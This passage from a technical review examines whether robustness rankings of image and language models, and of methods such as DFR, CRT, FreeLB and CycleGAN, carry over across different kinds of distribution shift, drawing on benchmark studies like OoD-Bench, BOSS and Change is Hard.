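Individual methods also rank differently on different shifts after the correction. SLIP adds a second training objective that uses images without captions. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning. Among models pretrained on YFCC, SLIP is 5.7 points ahead on ObjectNet, but WiSE-FT is 1.2 points ahead on ImageNetV2 and 2.3 on sketches. The gap on ObjectNet is large compared with the variation within each group, while the gap on sketches is not. Shi and colleagues are cautious about both methods because it isn't clear what counts as the training distribution for either.

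### Predicting one shifted dataset from others

The most direct test is *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* by Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), although Teney and colleagues later criticised how it selected models. It covers more than 31,000 networks, fine-tuned from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, and uses 36 datasets in ten tasks. Datasets in the same task share their labels but contain different kinds of images, so a network fine-tuned on a task's photographs can be tested on its paintings, cartoons and sketches. This gave 172 pairs of a training dataset and a shifted one.

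For each pair, they averaged a network's performance on the task's other shifted datasets and tested how well this average predicted accuracy on the one left out. The average was a better predictor than any other measure they compared, including in-distribution accuracy, and it still added significant information after they removed the part that in-distribution accuracy explained. Error on corrupted images did not add significant information. Its average rank correlation with error on the shifted dataset was 0.44, compared with 0.49 for in-distribution error, and it fell to 0.01 after the same adjustment.

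This is encouraging for anyone who can collect several shifted datasets, but the result is narrower than the number of networks suggests. Four of the ten tasks have only one shifted dataset, so there are no others to predict it from. These tasks include Camelyon17 and iWildCam, so the finding doesn't cover new hospitals, and it covers new places only through Terra Incognita. An average over several datasets is also steadier than the single shifted test that many developers have. Finally, the collection mixes architectures and training settings, and some of those settings kept networks from converging. Such networks will do badly on every shifted dataset, and a linear adjustment for in-distribution accuracy may not fully remove this effect.

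The results differed for networks with almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues considered whether the in-distribution test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If so, the same networks should have been best on every shifted dataset. Instead, their order seemed "largely random" from one pair of datasets to the next. This impression comes from plots, so it is weaker evidence than a correlation, but it applies to a developer with several equally accurate models.

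Even two shifts with the same description can give different results. Terra Incognita and iWildCam both test networks on images from wildlife cameras in new locations. On iWildCam, networks that were more accurate in distribution were clearly more accurate at the new locations. On Terra Incognita, networks either failed almost completely at the new location, or their accuracy there had no clear relationship to their in-distribution accuracy. This may be because each Terra Incognita dataset comes from a single location, so a network can learn the background along with the animals, whereas iWildCam's training images come from many cameras.

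Wenzel and colleagues also checked whether robustness on ImageNet's own shifts carries over to a new task after fine-tuning. Robustness on those shifts predicted shifted accuracy on the new task little better than ordinary ImageNet accuracy did. The test was weak because it included only nine pretrained networks, and their scores on the ImageNet shifts followed ordinary accuracy almost perfectly. A pretrained network well above that trend might still keep some of its advantage on the new task.

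## Is any robustness method best across kinds of shift?

Comparisons of around 20 methods on deliberately different kinds of shift have found no method that was best on all of them. In comparisons of only a few methods, DeepAugment and AugMix helped on corruptions and renditions but not on ImageNetV2. It is less clear how much of this inconsistency comes from the shifts themselves rather than from tuning, noise and small differences between methods.

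### Shifts as changes in attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They treat an image as a combination of attributes, such as the shape and colour of an object. One attribute is the label that the model has to predict, and the rest are nuisances. In a mammogram, the label might be whether there is cancer, and one nuisance might be the hospital that took the image. If y¹ to yᴷ are the attributes and x is the image, then

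$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\,p(x \mid y^{1:K}).$$

A shift changes only the first factor, which is how often each combination of attributes occurs. What a red square looks like stays the same. In the test data, all combinations are equally common. The training data can depart from this in three ways, shown here for a model that has to recognise shapes:

| Shift | Training data | Leading methods |
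|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most circles are red and most squares are blue | CycleGAN |
| Low-data drift | Only a handful of shapes are red | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data | No shape is red | Pretraining on four synthetic datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, a vision transformer or a multilayer perceptron on iWildCam |

Many of the tests in earlier sections, such as those with a new hospital or camera location, are closest to the unseen-data shift.

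CycleGAN is a network that learns to redraw an image with a different nuisance attribute, such as by turning a red circle blue. This supplies the combinations of attributes that a spurious correlation leaves out of the training data. Wiles and colleagues found that CycleGAN also helped under the other two shifts, but less than pretraining did. One likely reason is that CycleGAN can only imitate attribute values it has seen, and few or no training images show the values that matter under those shifts.

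Pretraining helped substantially in many settings, presumably because the network had already learned to ignore some changes in scale, position or colour. It did not always help on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the two datasets of real photographs, which are also the closest to what a clinic or a wildlife researcher would face.

The effect of an augmentation depended on whether it imitated something that varied in the data. Colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of training images, was essential on two synthetic datasets (Shapes3D and MPI3D) but harmed performance on the cell images of Camelyon17. A developer who tested it only on the synthetic images would have had good reason to adopt it, but it would have made a tissue classifier worse.

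Changing the task can change the results even when the images are the same. When the task on dSprites, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes, was to name the colour of shapes absent from training, every method generalised perfectly. Not every method did so when the task was to name the shape and the colours were new. With smaller training sets, hand-designed augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN continued to help. Label noise had less effect than training set size on how the methods compared.

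The results for spurious correlation and low-data drift are averages over all six datasets, so the method that leads on average may not lead on each one. Wiles and colleagues conclude that one cannot pick the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use two kinds of shift and give a formula for the size of each. They consider only features that don't determine the label, such as the colour of a digit. Let p be the distribution of these features in the training data and q their distribution in the test data. Let S be the set of feature values that occur in only one of the two, and T the set of those that occur in both. Then

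$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

*Diversity shift* measures how much of the data in two datasets has feature values that appear in only one of them. *Correlation shift* measures how much the relationship between features and labels differs between the datasets, for feature values that appear in both. It gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

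Suppose half the digits in a two-class task are red and half are green, and that 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones belong to the first class. If the test data swap these percentages, each colour contributes ½ × 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.4 to the correlation shift, for a total of 0.8. The diversity shift is zero. If every test digit is blue instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is zero.

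In real photographs nobody knows the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and estimated the two kinds of shift from the features it learned. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. They also found some correlation shift in ImageNetV2, even though its photographs look much like those in ImageNet. Researchers still use this division, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

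Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed to improve generalisation. For each method and dataset, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and repeated the whole search three times. A method gained a point for every dataset on which its accuracy was above the error bar for ordinary training, and lost a point for every dataset on which it was below. This table shows some of the totals:

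| Method | Four datasets with diversity shift | Three datasets with correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | −2 | −3 |
| MLDG | −4 | −1 |

No method had a positive total on both kinds of shift. But across all 15 methods, the two sets of totals are close to unrelated (Spearman correlation about −0.1, interval −0.6 to 0.4), so they are not evidence that a method has to give up robustness to one kind of shift to gain it on the other.

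The points are also a coarse measure. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, SagNet earned a point for beating ordinary training by 0.1 percentage points, although its own error bar was 0.4. It earned the point because the three repetitions of ordinary training gave an error bar of 0.0.

The published accuracies don't suggest that the kind of shift determines which methods do well. Methods ranked differently even on datasets with the same kind of shift, except that MLDG did worst on all four datasets with diversity shift. Without MLDG, the Spearman correlations between datasets with the same kind of shift range from −0.5 to 0.2 and average about −0.1. For example, PACS and Camelyon17 both have mainly diversity shift, but methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other.

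The same is true of correlation shift. IRM scored 60% on Coloured MNIST, twice the score of ordinary training. On a modified version of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it scored 1.8 points lower than ordinary training. Ye and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results follow any compelling pattern within either kind of shift. Their two measures describe datasets well, but a developer who knew that the coming shift was mainly a diversity shift would still not know which of these methods to choose.

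### Trading one spurious feature for another

Real data can contain several spurious features at once, and a method may deal with only one of them. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). *ExMap* (2024) describes the task as telling urban cars from country cars in 8,000 images, where both the background and a second object can be urban or rural. Li and colleagues also found that ImageNet models rely on watermarks, and made the ImageNet-W test set to test for this.

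"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" (Li et al., 2023) tested methods including background augmentation and style transfer on two image datasets, UrbanCars and ImageNet-W. On both, reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on others. The paper also proposes a method called Last Layer Ensemble and reports that it avoids this problem.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the effect with a linear model. Each image has a core cue, which the model should use, and several spurious ones. If a cue agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training data, its weight in logistic regression is the logit of p.

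The model adds the weights of the cues that point to the right answer and subtracts the weights of those that point to the wrong one. It is right when the total is positive. Randomizing a spurious cue in every training image reduces that cue's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose the core cue is right in 88% of images, the second object matches the label in 92% and the background matches it in 95%. The weights are then about 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9. The table shows the accuracy of three models if the core cue is also right in 88% of test images.

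| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained to ignore the background | Trained to ignore the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Background misleading | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Object misleading | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Both misleading | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking reverses completely. A developer who tested only with misleading backgrounds would choose the model trained to ignore the background, and that model fails on every image with a misleading object. Ordinary training is the safer choice if only one cue is likely to mislead, because the core cue combined with either the object or the background can outweigh the other. Without the background's influence, a misleading object outweighs the core cue.

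Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls as an intervention covers more spurious cues, even though other groups can get worse. The model classifies every group with an intact core cue correctly once that cue outweighs the remaining spurious cues combined. In the example, this requires covering both the background and the object. If the object matched the label in only 80% of training images, its weight would be 1.4 and covering the background would be enough.

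In simulations of this linear model, a group's accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Deep networks on synthetic and real images also showed the predicted pattern. But when the intervention changed only half of the training images, the trade-off was much weaker, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Many ordinary augmentations also leave some training images unchanged, so the trade-off may be milder in practice than in the table.

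Spurious features may interact in deep networks in ways they don't in Alavi's logistic model, where each weight is independent of the others. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on transformers, suggests but does not establish that a weak spurious feature can make a model rely less on a strong one.

Alavi's own method uses a model's mistakes to find candidate cues, then edits the images to change them. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that need group labels when it could use the exact editing operations that had produced the benchmarks. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but the gains were smaller than with exact edits.

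Developers can only account for the spurious features they know about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a test for known spurious features can confirm that a model avoids them, but not that it uses meaningful features instead.

### Different shifts need changes in different parts of the network

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They studied subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups change between training and use. Their main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. They distinguish four kinds of shift. Three closely match those of Wiles and colleagues: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance (Wiles's low-data drift) and attribute generalisation (Wiles's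 unseen data shift). The fourth is class imbalance, where some labels are rare in training.

Without group labels, existing methods consistently outperformed ordinary training under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance and made results worse under attribute generalisation.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor and the classifier that uses its features, then balanced the data for one part while training the other. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training.

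| Shift | Balanced features | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation, the ordinary network has apparently learned the features it needs but weights them wrongly, so retraining the classifier is enough. If an attribute value is rare, the features themselves may be poor, and if the value is missing, the training data contain no examples of it to balance. A method that adjusts only the classifier can therefore help a lot under one kind of shift and not at all under another, even when well tuned.

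### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used Yang and colleagues' published results to test whether different benchmarks favour the same methods. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular benchmarks, were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of images of objects and animals in settings such as grass, rock or dim light, were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

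Bell and colleagues suspected that some of these benchmarks were measuring something else. They therefore compared an ordinarily trained model with one that gives every group equal weight in training, which penalises the use of the spurious feature. Their measure is

$$K = \ln \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

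A high K means the spurious feature is a large part of what makes the task hard. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting makes the model slightly worse on the worst group. NICO++ is therefore hard for some other reason. This fits Yang and colleagues' classification, which lists NICO++ under the three kinds of shift other than spurious correlation. Much of the difference between results on Waterbirds and NICO++ may therefore come from the datasets having different kinds of shift.

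Another benchmark, ImageNetBG, was of little use for comparing methods. Ordinary training did about equally well on all of its groups, and the methods' worst-group accuracies had a standard deviation of only about two points.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer compute K for their own dataset and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the developer's own:

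| How the developer chooses a method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best average over all benchmarks (GroupDRO) | 71.5% |
| Best average over valid benchmarks (ReSample) | 72.3% |
| Best on the valid benchmark with the closest K | 71.8% |

Bell and colleagues report that using the closest benchmark to choose a method was best or tied for best on five of the eight datasets, but mostly by small margins. On MetaShift, where the spurious feature is whether a cat or dog is indoors, the method chosen this way scored 7.7 points worse than ReSample. Leaving out benchmarks that don't measure reliance on spurious features seems to help a little, but these results give no reason to expect that matching on K helps further.

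### Noise, tuning or a real difference?

DFR's reversal depends on which results table is used. In the main table of Yang and colleagues, where methods have no group labels, DFR is the best method on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%). Bell and colleagues took their figures from other tables in the same paper, where the average NICO++ score is about six points higher, probably because the methods had group labels. The Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks is negative in the figures they used but close to zero in the main table.

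NICO++ may also have too few images in its smallest groups to rank methods. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, GroupDRO scored 33.33%, ReSample 35.56% and Focal, the best method, 37.78%. These scores equal 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, as three training runs would give on a worst group of 15 images. If the scores did arise that way, GroupDRO and ReSample differ by one image in one run.

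Noise of this kind doesn't fully explain why the methods' scores fail to correlate across datasets. Judging by the published error bars in *OoD-Bench*, and again leaving out MLDG, the reliability of the scores is about 0.8 on PACS and Terra Incognita, 0.7 on Camelyon17 and 0.5 on OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles. If the methods' true scores were perfectly correlated across these four datasets, the measured scores would correlate at about 0.7 on average, but the actual average is about −0.1. The error bars come from only three repetitions and may not cover every source of noise, but the real noise would have to be much larger than they indicate to explain this gap.

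The methods seem to differ from dataset to dataset, but often by very little. Excluding MLDG, the gap between the best and worst methods is 3.3 points on PACS, 2.0 on Camelyon17 and 1.8 on OfficeHome, so a developer who picked the wrong method would lose little on these datasets. The gap is larger on Terra Incognita, at 6.8 points.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. On six of their datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best achievable on average, compared with only 1.8 points for stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy. The best method in their main table beats ordinary training by an average of 6.3 points. Tuning by overall accuracy could therefore easily produce a different ranking of methods than tuning by worst-class accuracy.

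Access to group labels can also change how methods rank. LISA led on Waterbirds with 87.0% in Bell and colleagues' runs, where it had the labels. In Yang and colleagues' table, it scored 77.5% without them, more than 11 points behind DFR. Labels can help only the methods that use them, so two careful studies can rank the same methods differently on the same dataset.

Studies also differ in how they use pretraining. Wiles and colleagues found that DANN, which trains features that don't reveal a nuisance attribute such as the hospital, was among the better methods for unseen data. In *OoD-Bench*, it did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets with diversity shift and 0.2 points better on Camelyon17. Nearly all the networks in *OoD-Bench* were pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Wiles and colleagues treated pretraining as a separate method. DANN may add less to a network that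 has already learned from pretraining to ignore many nuisances.

The reversals that are hardest to attribute to tuning are large and have a known cause. Balancing the classifier gained 8 to 12 points under two kinds of shift and nothing under the other two. Colour jitter was essential on some images and harmful on others because colour had a different role in each task. Rankings among methods with similar aims, such as those in *OoD-Bench*, are much less stable, and a lead of a point or two on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will lead on another.

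Some methods are rarely a bad choice, though seldom the best. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy. They also tested CRT, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains its classifier on balanced data. In their main table, CRT beat ordinary training on nine of 12 datasets, by as much as 33 points, and was never more than 1.7 points worse. But all four of its gains above five points came on datasets with class imbalance, so these results are weak evidence of how CRT would do with a new camera or hospital.

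## Do rankings of fine-tuned language models carry over between text shifts?

A language model fine-tuned on image captions may later be given science questions, legal contracts or sentences written to fool it. In December 2025, Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that does unusually well on one such shift also does so on others. They controlled for in-distribution accuracy, which most studies of text don't do.

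### Following one model through fine-tuning

Boglioni and colleagues tested models on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. They removed the pairs labelled neutral, so every question has a yes-or-no answer and guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three sizes of the 2024 model OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI and repeated each setting three times.

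During each run, they saved checkpoints and scored them on the training dataset's own test set and on seven others. They computed the partial correlation for each pair of the seven, using residuals from fitted curves. If the curves predict 80% on one test set and 60% on another, and a checkpoint scores 83% and 58%, its residuals are +3 and −2 points.

Boglioni and colleagues found no overall pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't get stronger as models grew, and they looked much the same whether the models were trained on SNLI or MNLI. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two test sets depends on the model and its training data as well as on the test sets.

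This table shows the best checkpoints' average accuracy for the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples.

| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General inference | 70.7% | 70.9% |
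| HANS | Pairs that catch common shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases and near-paraphrases with scrambled words | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT is 16 points better on SciTail's science questions, and OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS. A developer who used SciTail to choose between them would pick OPT, which does no better than guessing on PAWS. The same reversal appears after training on MNLI, so it isn't specific to one training set. OLMo2 makes about half as many errors as OPT on SNLI, but this higher in-distribution accuracy can't explain why it does so much worse on SciTail.

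The two models also differ in size, pretraining data and general quality, which is why Boglioni and colleagues look within a single run.

### How much the checkpoints can tell us

OPT was close to guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS at every size, even with 128 training examples. Seven test sets form 21 pairs, and 15 of those include at least one of these three, so most of OPT's partial correlations mean little. OLMo2 13B barely learned the task from 128 MNLI examples. It reached 61% on MNLI and 51–57% on everything else, while the smaller 7B version reached 75% on MNLI. The lack of a trend with size is therefore hard to interpret, because the larger model wasn't always better at the task.

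The checkpoints are also not independent, and a rough formula shows how much this matters. Let φ be the correlation between one residual and the next, and assume it is the same for both test sets. Then n checkpoints carry about as much information about the correlation as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}$$

independent models. With 60 checkpoints and φ at 0.8, that is about 13 models, and the 95% interval around a correlation of zero is ±0.55. For each number of training examples, seven models, two training sets and 21 pairs give 294 correlations. If none of the test sets were really related, about 15 of these would still lie outside that interval, some positive and some negative.

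The problem may be worse for OLMo2 than for OPT. OPT's scores on shifted data swing up and down during training, as Mosbach and colleagues found in 2023, but OLMo2's scores change smoothly, so OLMo2 probably has a higher φ and fewer effective observations.

Boglioni and colleagues fit one curve to all three runs of a setting. If one run generalises better than the others to every test set, its residuals will all be positive, and that run alone will make the partial correlations positive. Some runs did differ a lot. After training on 128 MNLI examples, OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Two runs in the high 90s and one near 50% would produce roughly those figures.

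Negative correlations could have an equally mundane cause. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of the questions in one test set and 40% in another. If one checkpoint outputs "yes" ten percentage points more often than another, regardless of the question, it will score two points higher on the first test set and two points lower on the second, even if the two checkpoints have the same language understanding.

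So the sign of the correlation may depend on the model, as Boglioni and colleagues conclude, or it may be mostly noise. Computing the correlations separately for each run would help to tell, by showing whether the same model gives the same signs each time. Their practical advice is sound either way, because the accuracies alone show that a good result on one of these test sets doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

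The experiment is also more relevant to deciding when to stop training than to choosing between finished models. Checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and training examples, while ten separately trained models might differ in other ways.

### Large collections of question-answering models

The models in that experiment learned from very few examples, which may affect how they generalise. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other question-answering datasets. The models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Most learned the task from SQuAD, and their SQuAD score largely determined how well they did on the shifted datasets. Architecture had no visible effect on robustness, and size had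 little effect.

ImageNet models show the same pattern, so agreement between two shifted datasets across this collection again doesn't help in choosing between models with equal SQuAD scores.

The exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. Some answered with no examples, some saw a few in the prompt, and others were fine-tuned on a few examples formatted as prompts. All three groups were above the trend for ordinary fine-tuned models. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. The OPT and OLMo2 models trained on 32 to 128 examples belong to this more robust kind, so the findings about them may not apply to models fine-tuned on a full dataset.

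The advantage of learning from a few examples carried over to most of the 15 datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with text from a search engine, models without fine-tuning lost their advantage, except for GPT-J and the largest OPT. The advantage was also relative to performance on SQuAD. The best model that learned from examples in its prompt did about as well on the shifted data as the best fine-tuned model, but scored over ten points lower on SQuAD. A developer whose data might resemble SQuAD would have good reason to prefer the fine-tuned model.

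The shape of the trend can also differ between datasets. On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, scores rose little as SQuAD scores improved to about 70, then rose sharply. Two models with SQuAD scores of 50 and 65 could therefore be nearly tied on DROP but far apart on another shift.

### When better models do worse on one text shift

Results on other text tasks fit a single line less well. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called BOSS from five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones. They chose shifted datasets that came from different sources, had little similarity in meaning and caused large drops in accuracy, which makes the shifted tests more varied than a convenient selection would be. For example, they kept only one of two popular sentiment datasets because both contain film reviews and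 are very similar by their measure.

Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the number of trainable weights. Accuracy on shifted data rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy for sentiment, for recognising names in text and for most tests of toxic language. For question answering it rose slowly and then quickly, as on DROP. For natural language inference it mostly fell and then rose. They suggest that middling models learn to rely on shared words, which hurts them on shifted data, and that better models learn to ignore this shortcut. On ANLI, at least, the effect is hard to separate from guessing, because scores ranged only from about 28% to 38% and guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

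Unlike on the other tests, models that did better on ordinary comments consistently did worse on AdvCivil, which contains online comments that an automated attack had altered to mislead a toxicity detector. If in-distribution accuracy correlated at −0.9 with accuracy on AdvCivil and at 0.9 with accuracy on another toxicity test, the two shifted tests would correlate at −0.81 even if nothing else linked them. A developer who looked only at the raw correlation would conclude that making a model more robust to one shift makes it less robust to the other, but there might be no such tradeoff among models with equal in-distribution accuracy.

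Rankings also reversed between a large language model and a small fine-tuned one. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, without any fine-tuning, scored 81% on AdvCivil, compared with 57% for the small model. On Implicit Hate, a collection of tweets whose hatefulness is often indirect, the small model led 64% to 53%. Yuan and colleagues warn that nobody can be sure which of these datasets are distribution shifts for a model pretrained on much of the public web.

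Methods meant to improve robustness had uneven effects too. Yuan and colleagues tried five, and FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, did best. The table gives the difference in percentage points between FreeLB and ordinary fine-tuning on each shifted dataset.

| Task | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Adversarial sentences +0.56, film reviews +1.50 | Tweets −2.02 |
| Toxic language | AdvCivil +6.08 | Implicit Hate −1.55, machine-written text −0.85 |
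| Language inference | Contracts +3.88, machine-written pairs +0.26 | ANLI −0.06 |
| Names in text | Legal text +2.83, social media +2.32 | News −2.44 |
| Question answering | News +1.26, SearchQA +2.10 | Adversarial questions −0.12 |

In every task, FreeLB helped on at least one shifted dataset and hurt on at least one other. Most of the changes are small, and the one large change, a gain on AdvCivil, is doubtful. In the first version of the paper, ordinary fine-tuning scores 57.5% on AdvCivil in one table and 50.7% in another for what should be the same model, and that gap is bigger than FreeLB's gain. Awadalla and colleagues tested FreeLB on question answering and saw no noticeable improvement in robustness, which is compatible with gains of a point or two.

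Large gains can also be misleading. EDA, which makes random edits to training sentences, raised accuracy on contracts by 9 points to 46.25% but lowered it on machine-written pairs by 17 points. Two other models with no training on the task both scored exactly 46.29% on the contracts, as they would if they gave the same answer to every question. EDA's score is almost identical, so its gain may not reflect any understanding of contracts.

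### Do text benchmarks favour the same training methods?

A developer may want to choose a method before training anything. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced a measure for this called *concurrence*. They trained each method separately on every benchmark, tested it on the same benchmark's ordinary test data, and correlated the methods' scores between benchmarks. High concurrence means that methods that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on the other after retraining, but a model trained on only one of them may still do poorly on the other.

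Six question-answering benchmarks written by people ranked 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 in similar orders, even though the benchmarks differ in their sources and in the reasoning they require. Kendall's correlation between benchmarks ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, so any two benchmarks put at least 84% of pairs of methods in the same order. The rankings agree strongly partly because the methods differ greatly in quality, since some predate pretrained models such as BERT and others build on them.

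Rankings were less similar across benchmarks when an older model had helped to select the questions. The benchmark ReCoRD excludes every question that the model SAN could answer. Methods weaker than SAN ranked quite differently on ReCoRD and SQuAD, but stronger methods ranked similarly on both. The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-A also changes at the accuracy of the network used to select ImageNet-A's photographs.

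Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found much less agreement when they applied the same measure to shifted tests. They studied compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model might learn "jump" and "turn left twice" and then have to carry out "jump twice". Most of the tasks are semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into a formal query, such as a database search. (Boglioni and colleagues describe the study as one of language inference, which is a mistake.)

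Sun and colleagues trained six methods on four datasets, which they split into training and test data in different ways. One split puts longer sentences in the test data, for instance, and another puts unfamiliar sentence patterns there. This gave 18 splits, including four without a deliberate shift.

| Splits compared | Average Kendall correlation | Pairs of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|
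| The same split with different seeds | 0.76 | 88% |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 | 77% |
| Two splits of synthetic data | 0.22 | 61% |
| One of each | 0.19 | 60% |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 | 61% |

The value of 0.76 is a practical ceiling, because repeating the same experiment doesn't reproduce the ranking exactly. Agreement on human-written data is fairly high by that standard. Across all the data, only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, which Sun and colleagues treat as high agreement. With only six methods, about four of the 153 pairs would reach 0.7 by chance if all the pairs were unrelated and each value came from a single ranking.

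Two splits could give different rankings even when they tested the same skill. All four datasets have a split that tests longer sentences, and the average correlation between these splits was 0.16. Splits of the same dataset that tested different skills correlated more strongly, at 0.38. A developer who wants to know how well a method handles longer sentences in medical notes would therefore learn little from how well it handles longer commands to a simulated robot.

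The individual scores are less discouraging for choosing the best method. T5, a pretrained model, came first on 13 of the 14 splits that test compositional generalisation and second by about a point on the other. A developer using almost any one of these splits would therefore have chosen T5, which was also best on nearly all the others. Kendall's correlation is low because it gives every pair of methods equal weight, including pairs that no developer would choose between.

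Some of those other pairs are practically tied. On one split of SCAN, the dataset of simple commands, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five methods scored between 0.0% and 0.4%, so the order of those five is close to meaningless. Sun and colleagues checked for such an effect by testing whether splits with lower average scores had lower agreement, and found no relationship. But the average on this split is 16.0%, almost all of it from T5, which hides the other methods' near-zero scores.

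Five of the ten pairs with high agreement consist of an ordinary split and a shifted one. This suggests that general competence accounts for much of the agreement that exists. Sun and colleagues don't control for competence, so their results can't show how methods with equal accuracy on ordinary splits would rank.

Sun and colleagues found one specific cause of disagreement between rankings. A pretrained model may already know the words that a test is supposed to hold back. When they replaced such words with invented ones and kept the sentence structure the same, pretrained models lost accuracy and the others didn't. The ranking of methods on the altered version of a GeoQuery split correlated at only 0.54 to 0.69 with the ranking on the original. For a SCAN split, the correlation was less than 0.3.

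### Removing one shortcut in language inference

For methods that target a known shortcut, the narrower question is whether they also reduce a model's reliance on other shortcuts. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) looks at two shortcuts in MNLI. Models learn that certain words, such as "not", signal a contradiction, and that many shared words between two sentences signal an implication. The paper points out that adding or changing training data to remove a bias requires knowing in advance how the bias works. Its own methods don't target these two biases specifically and, according to the paper, should also reduce similar lexical biases.

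Removing only one of these shortcuts can make a model worse, as with the backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars. Suppose a model relies on both and is given "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The doctor did not visit the lawyer". The word "not" correctly suggests a contradiction, while the shared words wrongly suggest that the first sentence implies the second. If training removes only the model's reliance on "not", the model will now get this example wrong.

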